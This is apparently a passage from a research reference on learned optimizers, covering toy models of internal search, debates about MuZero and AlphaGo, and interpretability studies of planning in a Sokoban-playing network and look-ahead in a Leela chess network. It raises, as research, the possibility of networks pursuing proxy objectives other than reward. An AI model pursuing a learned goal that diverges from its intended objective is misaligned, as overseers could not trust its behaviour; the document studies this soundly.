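| Situations $N$ | Best $x$ | Bits from heuristics | Total bits | Total without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 400 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

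For $N=400$ the formula gives $x=20$, but building such a search would take 4,000 bits, and the budget runs out at $x=10$. Internal search provides almost none of the optimization when there are 20 situations and all of it when there are 400.

More training doesn't necessarily mean more search. Doubling $P$ to 2,000 leaves the best $x$ at 1 for $N=20$ and at 5 for $N=100$, and all the extra bits go into heuristics. The best $x$ rises only for $N=400$, to about 14.

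In the model, $f(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, on the assumption that a search algorithm looks much the same in any environment. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that efficient searches contain a lot of knowledge about their domain. For example, many hard logic problems become easy for an algorithm that exploits special structure in them. One of the paper's writers agreed that $f(x)$ would vary, but expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build an optimizer.

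The objection is somewhat persuasive for MuZero. A search has to generate moves, predict their consequences and evaluate the results. MuZero's dynamics function already makes such predictions, but the representation and prediction functions can't call it, so a search inside either of them would need its own learned model of the game.

### Adding the hand-written search

The toy model has no term for a search that programmers supply. The extension below is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. Let the hand-written search provide $h$ bits in each situation (here $h$ is a number, not MuZero's representation function), so that the total becomes

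$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x+h.$$

If $h$ is constant, it adds the same amount for every $x$, so the best $x$ does not change. With 100 situations it is still 5. The agent performs better, but training favors an internal search as much as before.

The conjecture therefore needs returns to diminish fairly strongly. If each extra bit were merely worth less than the last, the agent with the most bits would still do best, and the same $x$ would still give the most bits. Either the extra bits must eventually become worthless, or the internal search must have some further drawback that eventually outweighs their value.

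Suppose 12 bits are enough for perfect play when $N=100$. Heuristics alone provide 10 bits, so without a hand-written search the network needs an $x$ of at least 2.8 to reach 12. If $h=1$, it needs an $x$ of only 1.1. If $h=2$, it needs no internal search, since $10+2=12$.

Even then, an internal search does not lower the score. With $h=2$, any $x$ from 0 to 10 gives at least 12 bits, so performance no longer depends on which of these values is used. The outcome would depend on other pressures, such as a preference for simpler networks.

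The two searches might also affect each other. If they rule out the same bad moves, they contribute little more together than either does alone. For $N=100$, if each bit of internal search made the hand-written search worth half a bit less, the best $x$ would fall from 5 to 2.5. If it instead made the hand-written search worth half a bit more, the best $x$ would rise to 7.5. The second case could happen in MuZero, because its tree search relies on the policy network to suggest good moves.

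A more basic problem with applying the conjecture to MuZero is that the calculation assumes training scores the network on the whole agent's performance, including the search's help. MuZero's loss instead applies to the networks' raw policy and value outputs, before the search can correct them. If the network misses a tactic that the search finds, the loss goes up even though the agent played the right move. For the network's loss, then, $h$ is zero, and a stronger search only makes the target harder to match.

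The conjecture fits TreeQN better, because training corrects the estimate its tree search produces. The built-in search therefore helps reduce the loss, so the other layers have less of it left to reduce.

### The argument about AlphaGo

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended something like the conjecture in a forum discussion about AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero. He had suggested that training might produce a learned optimizer in a system like the language model GPT-3, but not in one like AlphaGo or MuZero. Another commenter pointed out that gradient descent also trained the networks in AlphaGo and MuZero.

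Byrnes replied that people don't normally use "mesa-optimizer" for a search that humans wrote, and then considered whether each pass through the network might contain a second planner. Byrnes couldn't rule this out but doubted it, because there seemed to be no incentive to learn a second planner when the program already had one, and because a residual network (the type AlphaZero and MuZero use) didn't seem capable of anything so complicated.

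The other commenter didn't remember how AlphaGo was trained, but argued that its value network would be more likely to search as well if it learned to predict the outcome of games guided by tree search. Byrnes replied, "I guess you're right about that."

MuZero meets the commenter's condition, since its value function learns from games in which the search chose the moves. Suppose White has a forced win in five moves. Players who search will usually find it, so a value function that only counts stones or pieces will often predict the wrong winner. Weaker players would miss the win more often, so training on their games would put less pressure on the value function to detect it. The policy network's visit-count targets create similar pressure.

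Byrnes was right to concede that the argument from incentives fails, but the doubt about what residual networks can do remains. Training a network to predict a search's results also doesn't necessarily train it to search. It could learn patterns that usually accompany a forced win, such as an exposed king, without following any moves.

In the discussion of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, one of its writers put AlphaZero without its tree search at about the level of an International Master, the chess title below grandmaster. The writer suspected that the policy network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. A hand-written search might therefore reduce the benefit of a learned one without removing it.

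A critic in that discussion expected that a large enough bundle of heuristics could play chess well without any search. Another commenter answered with an invented game in which two players take turns adding A or B to a string of text. After each turn, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with its output. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. Good moves in this game have no recognizable pattern, so a player who hasn't memorized the answers has to try the continuations. The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, without defining them. Go is somewhere between this game and tic-tac-toe, because patterns explain much of good play but some positions depend on exact calculation.

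### Is the network only a cache?

A different debate produced the view that AlphaZero's network is a stored version of its search. Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, describes reward as a tool for controlling how training changes a network, and denies that training with reward makes a system pursue reward. A commenter mocked this argument for setting aside systems that plan, such as AlphaZero. Turner replied that training an evaluator on reward and improving it with tree search doesn't guarantee that the whole system optimizes reward. The system might instead optimize something that accompanied reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. Turner would agree that the system optimizes reward if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward itself, but thought that it didn't.

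The commenter answered that AlphaZero does pursue reward, because with enough time its tree search would reach the game's actual endings and correct any errors in the network's estimates. On this view the network is just "a cache or an amortization of the search algorithm". The commenter also noted that Go and chess programs that use tree search are well known for giving up territory or pieces to make a win safer when ahead, and for taking large risks when behind. This makes sense for a search that scores only wins and losses and ignores the margin.

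The commenter is right about an unlimited search that uses the exact rules, but no program can run one in chess or Go. For most of the game, AlphaZero's search stops at unfinished positions, so the value function's estimates determine many of its moves. In MuZero, errors in the trained networks that supply rewards, positions and values would affect even an unlimited search.

The word "cache" also leaves the main question open. An ordinary cache looks up stored answers, but a Go network must compute answers for positions it has never encountered. It could do this by recognizing patterns or by following a few lines of play, and either method would reproduce the results of a larger search with less computation. Calling the network a cache rules out a learned optimizer only if all the comparison of alternatives took place during training. It is far from obvious how such a network could manage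 without comparing anything. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), Eric Jang, who trained in neural networks for robotics, calls it "very mysterious" that ten layers can amortize such a deep search.

Researchers could test these views by labelling one set of Go positions with visit counts from searches of 50, 200 and 800 simulations, then training identical networks on each set of labels. If imitation encourages internal search, the networks that learn from larger searches should do more of it, up to the limit of what they can compute. If the strong cache view is right, those networks should give better answers without comparing futures. Byrnes's original argument most clearly implies that a model-free agent with the same architecture should contain more internal search than any of these networks, because it has no other planner.

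### What the network's design allows

An incentive to search has no effect if training can't find a search algorithm or the network can't run one. One condition Hubinger and colleagues list is reachability, which means gradient descent needs a path along which nearly every small step lowers the loss. Much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all, since generating moves is useless without a way to judge them. A heuristic is useful by itself, which favours the cache view.

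Training a network to imitate a tree search could make it easier for the network to learn a search of its own. The visit counts provide a target for every move, so detecting even a single forced reply helps the network match the target slightly better. The targets also get harder gradually, because the search improves along with the networks that guide it. If an internal search develops this way, it should follow short forcing sequences at first and longer ones as training continues. A cache would instead accumulate more patterns, without a common procedure that produces them.

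The usual argument for expecting a network to learn a search is simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output the path through one long maze. Listing every turn takes a lot of information, but a general path-finding procedure can be short. Training that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a search that can solve any maze, even if the network only ever has to solve one.

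*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that this reasoning is much weaker for modern deep learning, where a network uses a fixed amount of computation and training doesn't strongly favour short descriptions. A search program is short partly because it can repeat a few instructions for a long time, which a feed-forward network can't do. MuZero's training penalizes large weights, but a network with small weights isn't necessarily a simple program. If the hand-written search already provided all the bits the agent needed, a simplicity bias could even work against a learned search, because a second planner would add complexity.

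Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to discourage learned optimizers, because it favors doing the work in advance. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem is never a learned optimizer. Ordinary networks have a fixed limit on running time instead of a penalty. Each pass takes the same time whatever the layers compute, so a search adds no running time if it fits within the layers and can't run otherwise.

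A single pass can't contain anything like the 800 simulations that MuZero runs per move in board games. It might manage a cruder comparison of 27 lines of play, from three moves, three replies to each and three answers to each reply. A network can process many lines in parallel within a layer, but looking another move ahead probably takes more layers. An internal search should therefore fail mostly when the decisive sequence is long, whereas a cache should fail mostly when the position is unfamiliar. Byrnes's doubts about residual networks are convincing for a full planner but much less so for a small one. The AXRP podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) discusses evidence of look-ahead in a chess network that gets only one pass per move.

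A larger network has room for more complicated algorithms, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to make learned optimizers more likely. But it also has room for more heuristics. The critic who doubted that chess requires search suspected that if a network did perform a tree search, a larger one trained the same way might not. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a network will learn to search, since it may be too small to fit a search or so large that it doesn't need one.

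Memory gives a clearer advantage because a recurrent network can store intermediate results and keep working on them, so its search doesn't have to finish in one pass. In *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a recurrent agent solved substantially more Sokoban puzzles than a residual network with over twice as many parameters. Extra thinking steps helped it solve more, and the puzzles that needed those steps tended to have longer solutions. Extra time wouldn't improve a store of finished answers, so this result is evidence that the agent didn't rely only on one. However, this agent had no hand-written search to imitate or rely on.

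## Can ordinary training build a planner inside a network?

The recurrent Sokoban agent in *Pacing Outside the Box* is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a type of network that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). A DRC agent is model-free. It has no separate world model or planner, and training only adjusts its weights to earn more reward. If such a network still learns to plan, the policy network of a model-based agent could too. Hamrick and colleagues also used a DRC as the dynamics function of their Sokoban agent.

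Researchers now understand the inner workings of a DRC better than those of almost any other game-playing network of its size.

### The game and the network

A Sokoban player has to push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels in these experiments are 10×10 grids, including a border of walls, with four boxes and four targets. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses 0.01 points per step in the original work and 0.1 in some later studies. Most of the test levels aren't among the 900,000 training levels, so memorizing solutions is little help.

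The version most researchers study, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs all of them three times, called ticks, before each move. An encoder first turns the picture of the board into a grid of numbers. Each layer keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. The first number at every square forms one map of the board, called a channel, the second number forms another, and so on.

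Each layer updates every square using the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, applying the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the board. Information spreads about one square per update, apart from a shortcut that passes averages and maximums across the whole board. With three layers and three ticks, the network makes nine updates in sequence for each move, and its memory carries over to the next. A small final network converts the memory into probabilities for the four directions and an estimate of future reward.

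Guez and colleagues did not want to build a particular planning method into the network, but this spatial layout still suits Sokoban very well, because a push also moves a box by one square. An agent with an ordinary recurrent memory and no spatial layout solved 74 percent of the test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 99 percent for DRC(3,3).

### Extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. The DRC met all three conditions. It outperformed several networks with built-in planning structures, including I2A, which imagines futures with a learned model and scored 84 percent, and a close relative of TreeQN, which scored 57 percent. After training on levels with four boxes, the DRC performed only 3.5 percent worse on levels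 with seven. When the experimenters made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy and found the same effect. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels from 76.6 to 81.3 percent. In the levels it solved only with thinking steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

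The agent also gains extra computing time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps eliminate about 75 percent of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced many of their circles with standing still, which suggests that most of the circling serves to give the agent time to compute.

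However, a network could use the extra time to improve a rough guess without comparing possible futures. Guez and colleagues accepted this ambiguity and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that reproduces a planner's choices almost perfectly. It probably shouldn't if the goal is to judge how well an agent plays. But to find out whether the network contains a search with its own objective, we have to examine its internal computations.

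### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three criteria for planning. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. These are close to the first three of the four tests, but an agent could meet the second criterion by evaluating a single plan and then repairing it, without comparing alternatives. None of the criteria concerns whose objective the plans serve.

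They guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For each square, they asked which direction the agent would next step onto it from, and which direction a box would next leave it in. Each question has five answers: up, down, left, right and never. They got the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level.

Their simplest probe takes the 32 numbers $g$ that one layer stores for a square and computes a score for each answer $k$:

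$$l_k=w_k\cdot g.$$

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Training on 3,000 games sets its weights $w_k$, which number only $5\times 32=160$.

A probe might score well by computing the answer from the board, even if the network never did. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the probes small and training identical ones on the raw board. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and gives few false positives. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored 0.91 to 0.93 in all four directions. Probes on the raw board scored only about 0.4, even when given the neighbouring squares.

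Researchers can also miss a plan by probing for it in the wrong form. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, using the memory of the whole board and 64 times as many weights. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network's plan seems to be more like a map covered in arrows than a list of moves, and an experimenter who looked only for a list might have concluded that there was no plan.

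The opposite mistake is to find information that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues tested for this by changing the memory just enough to alter a probe's answer, and then checking whether the agent's behavior changed to match:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score (%) | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push from a square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
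| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of the possible alternatives worked. It is arguably fairer for box pushes, because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have trapped a box. The probe for the next box predicted it fairly well but gave almost no control over it. The network may still use this information, since the probe may have read it from numbers that merely correlate with the ones the network uses.

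### Plans that change before the agent moves

Bush and colleagues applied their probes after every tick and could see plans forming. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target, but pushing it there would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at a time. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route mid-game, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan sometimes stayed the same.

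The researchers selected these examples, mostly from levels they built by hand, so the examples show what the network can do but not how often it does so. A more systematic test used levels with a corridor that has a target at its entrance and a box beside the target. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate point but blocks the way to another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this if a path has to grow back from the far end to the entrance before it can affect the first move.

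To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction to those at the first square of the long one ($g'=g+w_k$). In the third layer, these edits made the agent solve the level by the long route in 98.8 percent of cases for agent paths and 80.6 percent for box routes. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases, respectively.

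The DRC therefore represents future steps and uses them causally, which is look-ahead. It was less clear whether it compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They couldn't find two plans represented at the same time, or a separate value for each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

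### Channels that hold the plan

A year later, some of the same researchers looked at the network's weights directly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the three layers by hand. They found that most had a recognizable meaning, so they could read the plan without a probe.

The researchers call the channels that hold the plan "path channels". A typical one stands for a direction, and a strong activation at a square means a box there will be pushed that way. If a box has to go two squares down and then two squares right, a "down" channel is active at the box's square and the one below it, and a "right" channel is active at the next two squares. Of the 59 path channels, 20 are for box movements, 10 are for the agent's own movements, and 29 combine directions. Most of the other 37 channels hold the next move, the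 positions of objects, or nothing the researchers could identify.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This avoids conflicts that a single map of arrows would have. If one box must cross a square going right and another must later cross it going down, the second push stays in a long-term channel until the first has happened, then moves into a short-term one.

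To check these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the information a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. There are more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 percent. The plan is therefore mostly in the path channels, although the others help somewhat on difficult levels.

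The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3 percent of cases for box-movement channels, up from 82.5 percent with the earlier probes, and in 53.2 percent for agent-movement channels, up from 20.7 percent. The weak result for agent movements in 2024 was therefore partly due to the probe. The 53.2 percent figure is still an underestimate, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. Edits to the channels that collect the next action worked 99.7 percent of the time, but those channels are only one stage away from the output, so this result is little evidence about planning.

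### How the network builds a route

The network builds routes using four mechanisms, all of which Taufeeque and colleagues traced to particular weights.

1. **Starting a route.** Kernels in the encoder detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate path channels on the squares next to them. This creates short pieces of route that lead away from boxes and towards targets.
2. **Extending it.** Other kernels copy an activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Forward kernels extend routes from boxes, and backward kernels extend them from targets. A separate set passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, which makes a turn. The weights for going straight are larger, so a route tends to turn only where it can't continue.
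3. **Pruning it.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the route, weakening it from the dead end towards the last junction.
4. **Choosing between directions.** At each square, the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another, so the strongest gradually silences the rest. The researchers call this winner-takes-all.

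The extension kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, which is a small part of a world model. No training objective required the network to predict this.

Pruning shows most clearly in a 20×20 level that the researchers designed for the purpose. A route growing backward from the target reached a junction, went straight on and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back to the junction and weakened the choice to go straight, so the other branch could grow until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the finished plan went through the wall. Across 512 ordinary levels, a similar edit kept the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The short-term figure is probably lower because winner-takes-all also produces negative values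 in those channels.

### One route, tick by tick

Taufeeque and colleagues followed the network through a level with one box and two equally good routes to the target, down and then right or right and then down. Counting ticks from the start of the level, with three to each move:

- **Tick 2.** Both routes are already faintly visible near the box and the target. On the box's own square, "down" and "right" are about equally active.
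- **Ticks 3 to 5.** The straight kernels lengthen all the pieces from both ends, and the turning kernels fill in the corners. Negative activations stop the growth at the target and at obstacles.
- **Tick 6.** Winner-takes-all settles the conflict on the box's square in favour of "down".
- **Ticks 7 and 8.** The extension kernels finish and stabilize the chosen route.

The tie breaks in favour of "down" because that channel reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does. A simplified version with invented weights shows how a small difference is enough. Let $d$ and $r$ be the two activations on the box's square, and suppose that each tick replaces them with

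$$d'=1.5d-0.4r,\qquad r'=1.4r-0.4d.$$

If both start at 0.50, they become 0.55 and 0.50 after one tick, 0.75 and 0.42 after three, and 0.95 and 0.29 after four. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels in the real network, both routes remained active.

Knowing the mechanism also allowed the researchers to repair the network. On much larger boards, activations faded after 10 to 15 squares, so distant boxes and targets never connected. Multiplying the weights that carry the memory forward by 1.2 allowed the network to solve a 40×40 version of the dead-end level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix says 1.2 works and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) The network's final part accepts only 10×10 boards, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads off the next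 action, but the planning still used the original kernels, strengthened. Memorized patterns for small boards would be unlikely to extend so far.

### Is it a learned optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues think ordinary training can build a planner inside a network. In the DRC, they identify a planning process and what they regard as a learned value function. They write that their work answers the question of whether "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", meaning learned optimizers that act to reach a goal. Earlier researchers had argued that some language-model-style networks solve a small regression problem internally, but that isn't the behavior of an agent.

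On their account, the path activations are the value function. Targets spread positive activation along the routes, obstacles spread negative activation, and the network selects the direction with the most activation. The activations are similar to a table of how good each action is at each square. Unlike the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for each step, they don't get weaker as a route gets longer.

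The agent still usually takes short routes, which the researchers attribute to timing. Routes grow a few squares per tick, so a short one normally connects first and suppresses the others. They tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, because its straight final stretch arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one.

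The case for internal search is now fairly good. In the two-route example, the network represents both the route the agent takes and one it never takes, and the choice depends on competition between them. This answers much of the doubt from 2024, when the researchers had found neither simultaneous plans nor a way of choosing between them. The search is unusual, though, because it compares directions at a square instead of complete plans, and it never gives a plan a total score.

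The evidence on the fourth test, whether the component has an objective of its own, is weaker because the same activation represents the plan and measures its strength. The missing step penalty also counts against the claim as much as for it. If the network prefers short routes only because they finish first, this preference is a by-product of how the search runs rather than part of a standard that the network stores and applies. The network's choice of the longer route also suggests this, since it chose that route for its straighter ending, which has nothing to do with how good a route is.

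The network does estimate the future reward of its plans elsewhere. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could reconstruct this estimate almost perfectly from the network's memory across the whole board. They suspected that the estimate was mostly a count of the squares the agent would step on. But they saw no sign of separate estimates for competing plans, so the part of the network that accounts for length doesn't seem to determine the route.

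The DRC does appear to have a goal in a looser sense, which is to connect boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that it still draws routes between boxes and targets in levels with six boxes, and even in levels where the agent is missing and nothing can move. An experimenter could test how explicit this goal is by writing a false target into the channels that mark target positions. If routes grew towards an empty floor square and the agent pushed a box there, the search would at least take its destination from something the network stores. Changing the *kind* of thing it seeks, such as by replacing "red" with "blue" in the maze example, would be a harder test, because many separate encoder kernels detect targets.

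The DRC is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce an internal search, but it doesn't settle whether training can produce a learned optimizer in the full 2019 sense. Someone who accepts Demski's broader view of optimization would call the DRC a learned optimizer. The gap between the DRC's standard and the reward is harmless. Taking 13 squares instead of 7 loses at least 0.6 points, compared with the 10 earned for finishing the level, and the researchers had to tamper with the DRC's memory to make it take the longer route.

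### Beyond one network and one puzzle

The mechanism recurs across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC(3,3) networks that started from different random weights, and they found the inhibition between directions in most of them. In the main network, the winner-takes-all pattern formed early. It was absent after 10 million training steps and fully formed after 19 million, less than 1 percent of the way through training. Bush and colleagues found that the plan became readable at about the same point in training as the agent began to benefit from thinking time.

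This speed is relevant to the worry that gradient descent can't reach a search algorithm because most of the algorithm must be in place before any of it helps. In the DRC, a kernel that extends a route by one square probably helps immediately with boxes close to their targets. The network then builds longer routes by applying the same kernel again. Gradient descent might not reach a search algorithm this easily in a network without repeated layers, or in a game without such a regular board.

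Sokoban also suits this kind of search unusually well. Boxes and targets mark both ends of every route, so the network can work from each end towards the middle. Chess has no fixed final position to work back from, and an opponent makes half the moves. Bush and colleagues also obtained preliminary probing results in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

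Even in Sokoban, the explanation covers how the network finds a route for a box, but not how it decides which box to push first or when to switch between boxes, which is often the hardest part of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, can change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

The most important result for agents like MuZero comes from a feed-forward residual network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on Sokoban. They could read future box pushes from it with an F1 score of 84.5 percent, about as well as from the DRC. Its plan improved from layer to layer within a single pass but not from one move to the next, because the network has no memory and starts again each time. A feed-forward network can therefore hold a long plan. The researchers traced route-building and route-comparing kernels only in the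 DRC, so the residual network may have arrived at its plan differently.

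## Does the policy network that guides a chess search look ahead by itself?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero, with a policy network that supplies the prior for a hand-written tree search. The network learns to match a search's visit counts, as MuZero's does, so any searching it could do on its own would lower its loss. Researchers can also remove the tree search and study the network alone, which then has to choose a move in a single pass through its layers.

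The network is still strong without the search. On the chess site Lichess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent scores roughly three quarters of the points in their games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, report that an account running a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached ratings above 2600, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran the same network that Jenner and colleagues analyzed and got ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit. This second account played only against other programs and chose its first five moves partly at random, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

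### One token for each square

This Leela network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a separate list of numbers for each one. Similarly, Leela's network keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares.

The network has 15 layers. In each layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes every square separately. Each head has 64×64 = 4,096 attention weights, which set how much information each square takes from each other square. At the end, the network scores a move using only the numbers at the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target).

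Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about *future* moves on those moves' squares. If so, experimenters would know where to look for it.

Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected puzzles that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line for both sides. The shortest lines have three moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and consist of the first move, the opponent's reply and the follow-up. The researchers discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network gave any of the solver's moves more than a 10 percent chance, or if the full network gave any of them less than 50 percent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83 percent of them, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because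 the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

### Activation patching, step by step

In one of these puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal representation of h4 should contain information about the rook move before White plays the knight move.

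Activation patching tests this by mixing two runs of the network:

1. The experimenter runs the network on the original board, where it prefers the knight move.
2. The experimenter makes a small change to the board that turns the knight move into a mistake, runs the network again and saves all its activations. In this puzzle the change is on h6, which lies on the file where the rook gives mate.
3. The experimenter runs the original board once more, but replaces the numbers at one square in one layer with those from the altered board. The later layers then continue as usual.
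4. The drop in the log odds of the knight move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, measures how much the network relied on what that square held.

Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept those that cut the full network's probability for the right move to below 10 percent while barely affecting the small network. A crude change, such as an enemy pawn attacking g6, would also have shifted the small network's choice.

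In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect, because the two boards differ only there. In the middle layers, patching h4 has the largest effect, and in the late layers, patching g6 does, because the network uses that square to produce its answer.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the follow-up's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 percent to about 37 percent.

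The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

### From the follow-up back to the first move

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries it there. In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the follow-up's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

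They also found heads whose attention follows the way a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could be computing what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the follow-up's target square through the heads for the piece that moves there. They left open the connection to the square where that piece now stands, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

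Finally, they trained a probe to find the follow-up's target square. For each square $y$, the probe computes a score from the numbers $h_y$ at that square and the numbers $h_{t}$ at the first move's target:

$$\text{score}(y)=(Uh_y)\cdot(Vh_{t}),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are small trained matrices. The probe picked the right square 92 percent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network. Such high accuracy is possible partly because the selected puzzles have one clear line, which the network solves.

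In these puzzles, the network represents a future step and uses it to choose the present one, so it passes the first two of the four tests. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. When the reply lands on a different square from the first move, nearly all the effects are smaller, and the single weight in layer 12 no longer matters more than the head's other weights.

### How far ahead?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the follow-up piece and the fifth move landed elsewhere. It almost vanished when the fifth move landed on the square that the opponent had just moved to.

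The evidence that the network looks ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz collected about 2,200 seven-move puzzles and found that patching the seventh move's square usually had a small effect. The probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the network's limit. The third move is a safer estimate of how far the network reliably looks ahead, and whether it reaches the fifth depends on the position.

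The layer-12 head also carries information back from the fifth move, and occasionally from the seventh. It seems to respond to how the target squares are arranged, whether they appear early or late in the line. It treats a sacrifice that starts on the third move much like one that starts on the first. This is some evidence that the network reuses one procedure instead of storing a separate one for each depth.

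### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues followed one line in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines. Cruz looked for positions where it might. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. After each first move, it had to give at least 70 percent to one reply, and then at least 70 percent to one follow-up. Neither line could end in mate, and the two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares. Of about 4 million puzzles, around 600 met all the conditions.

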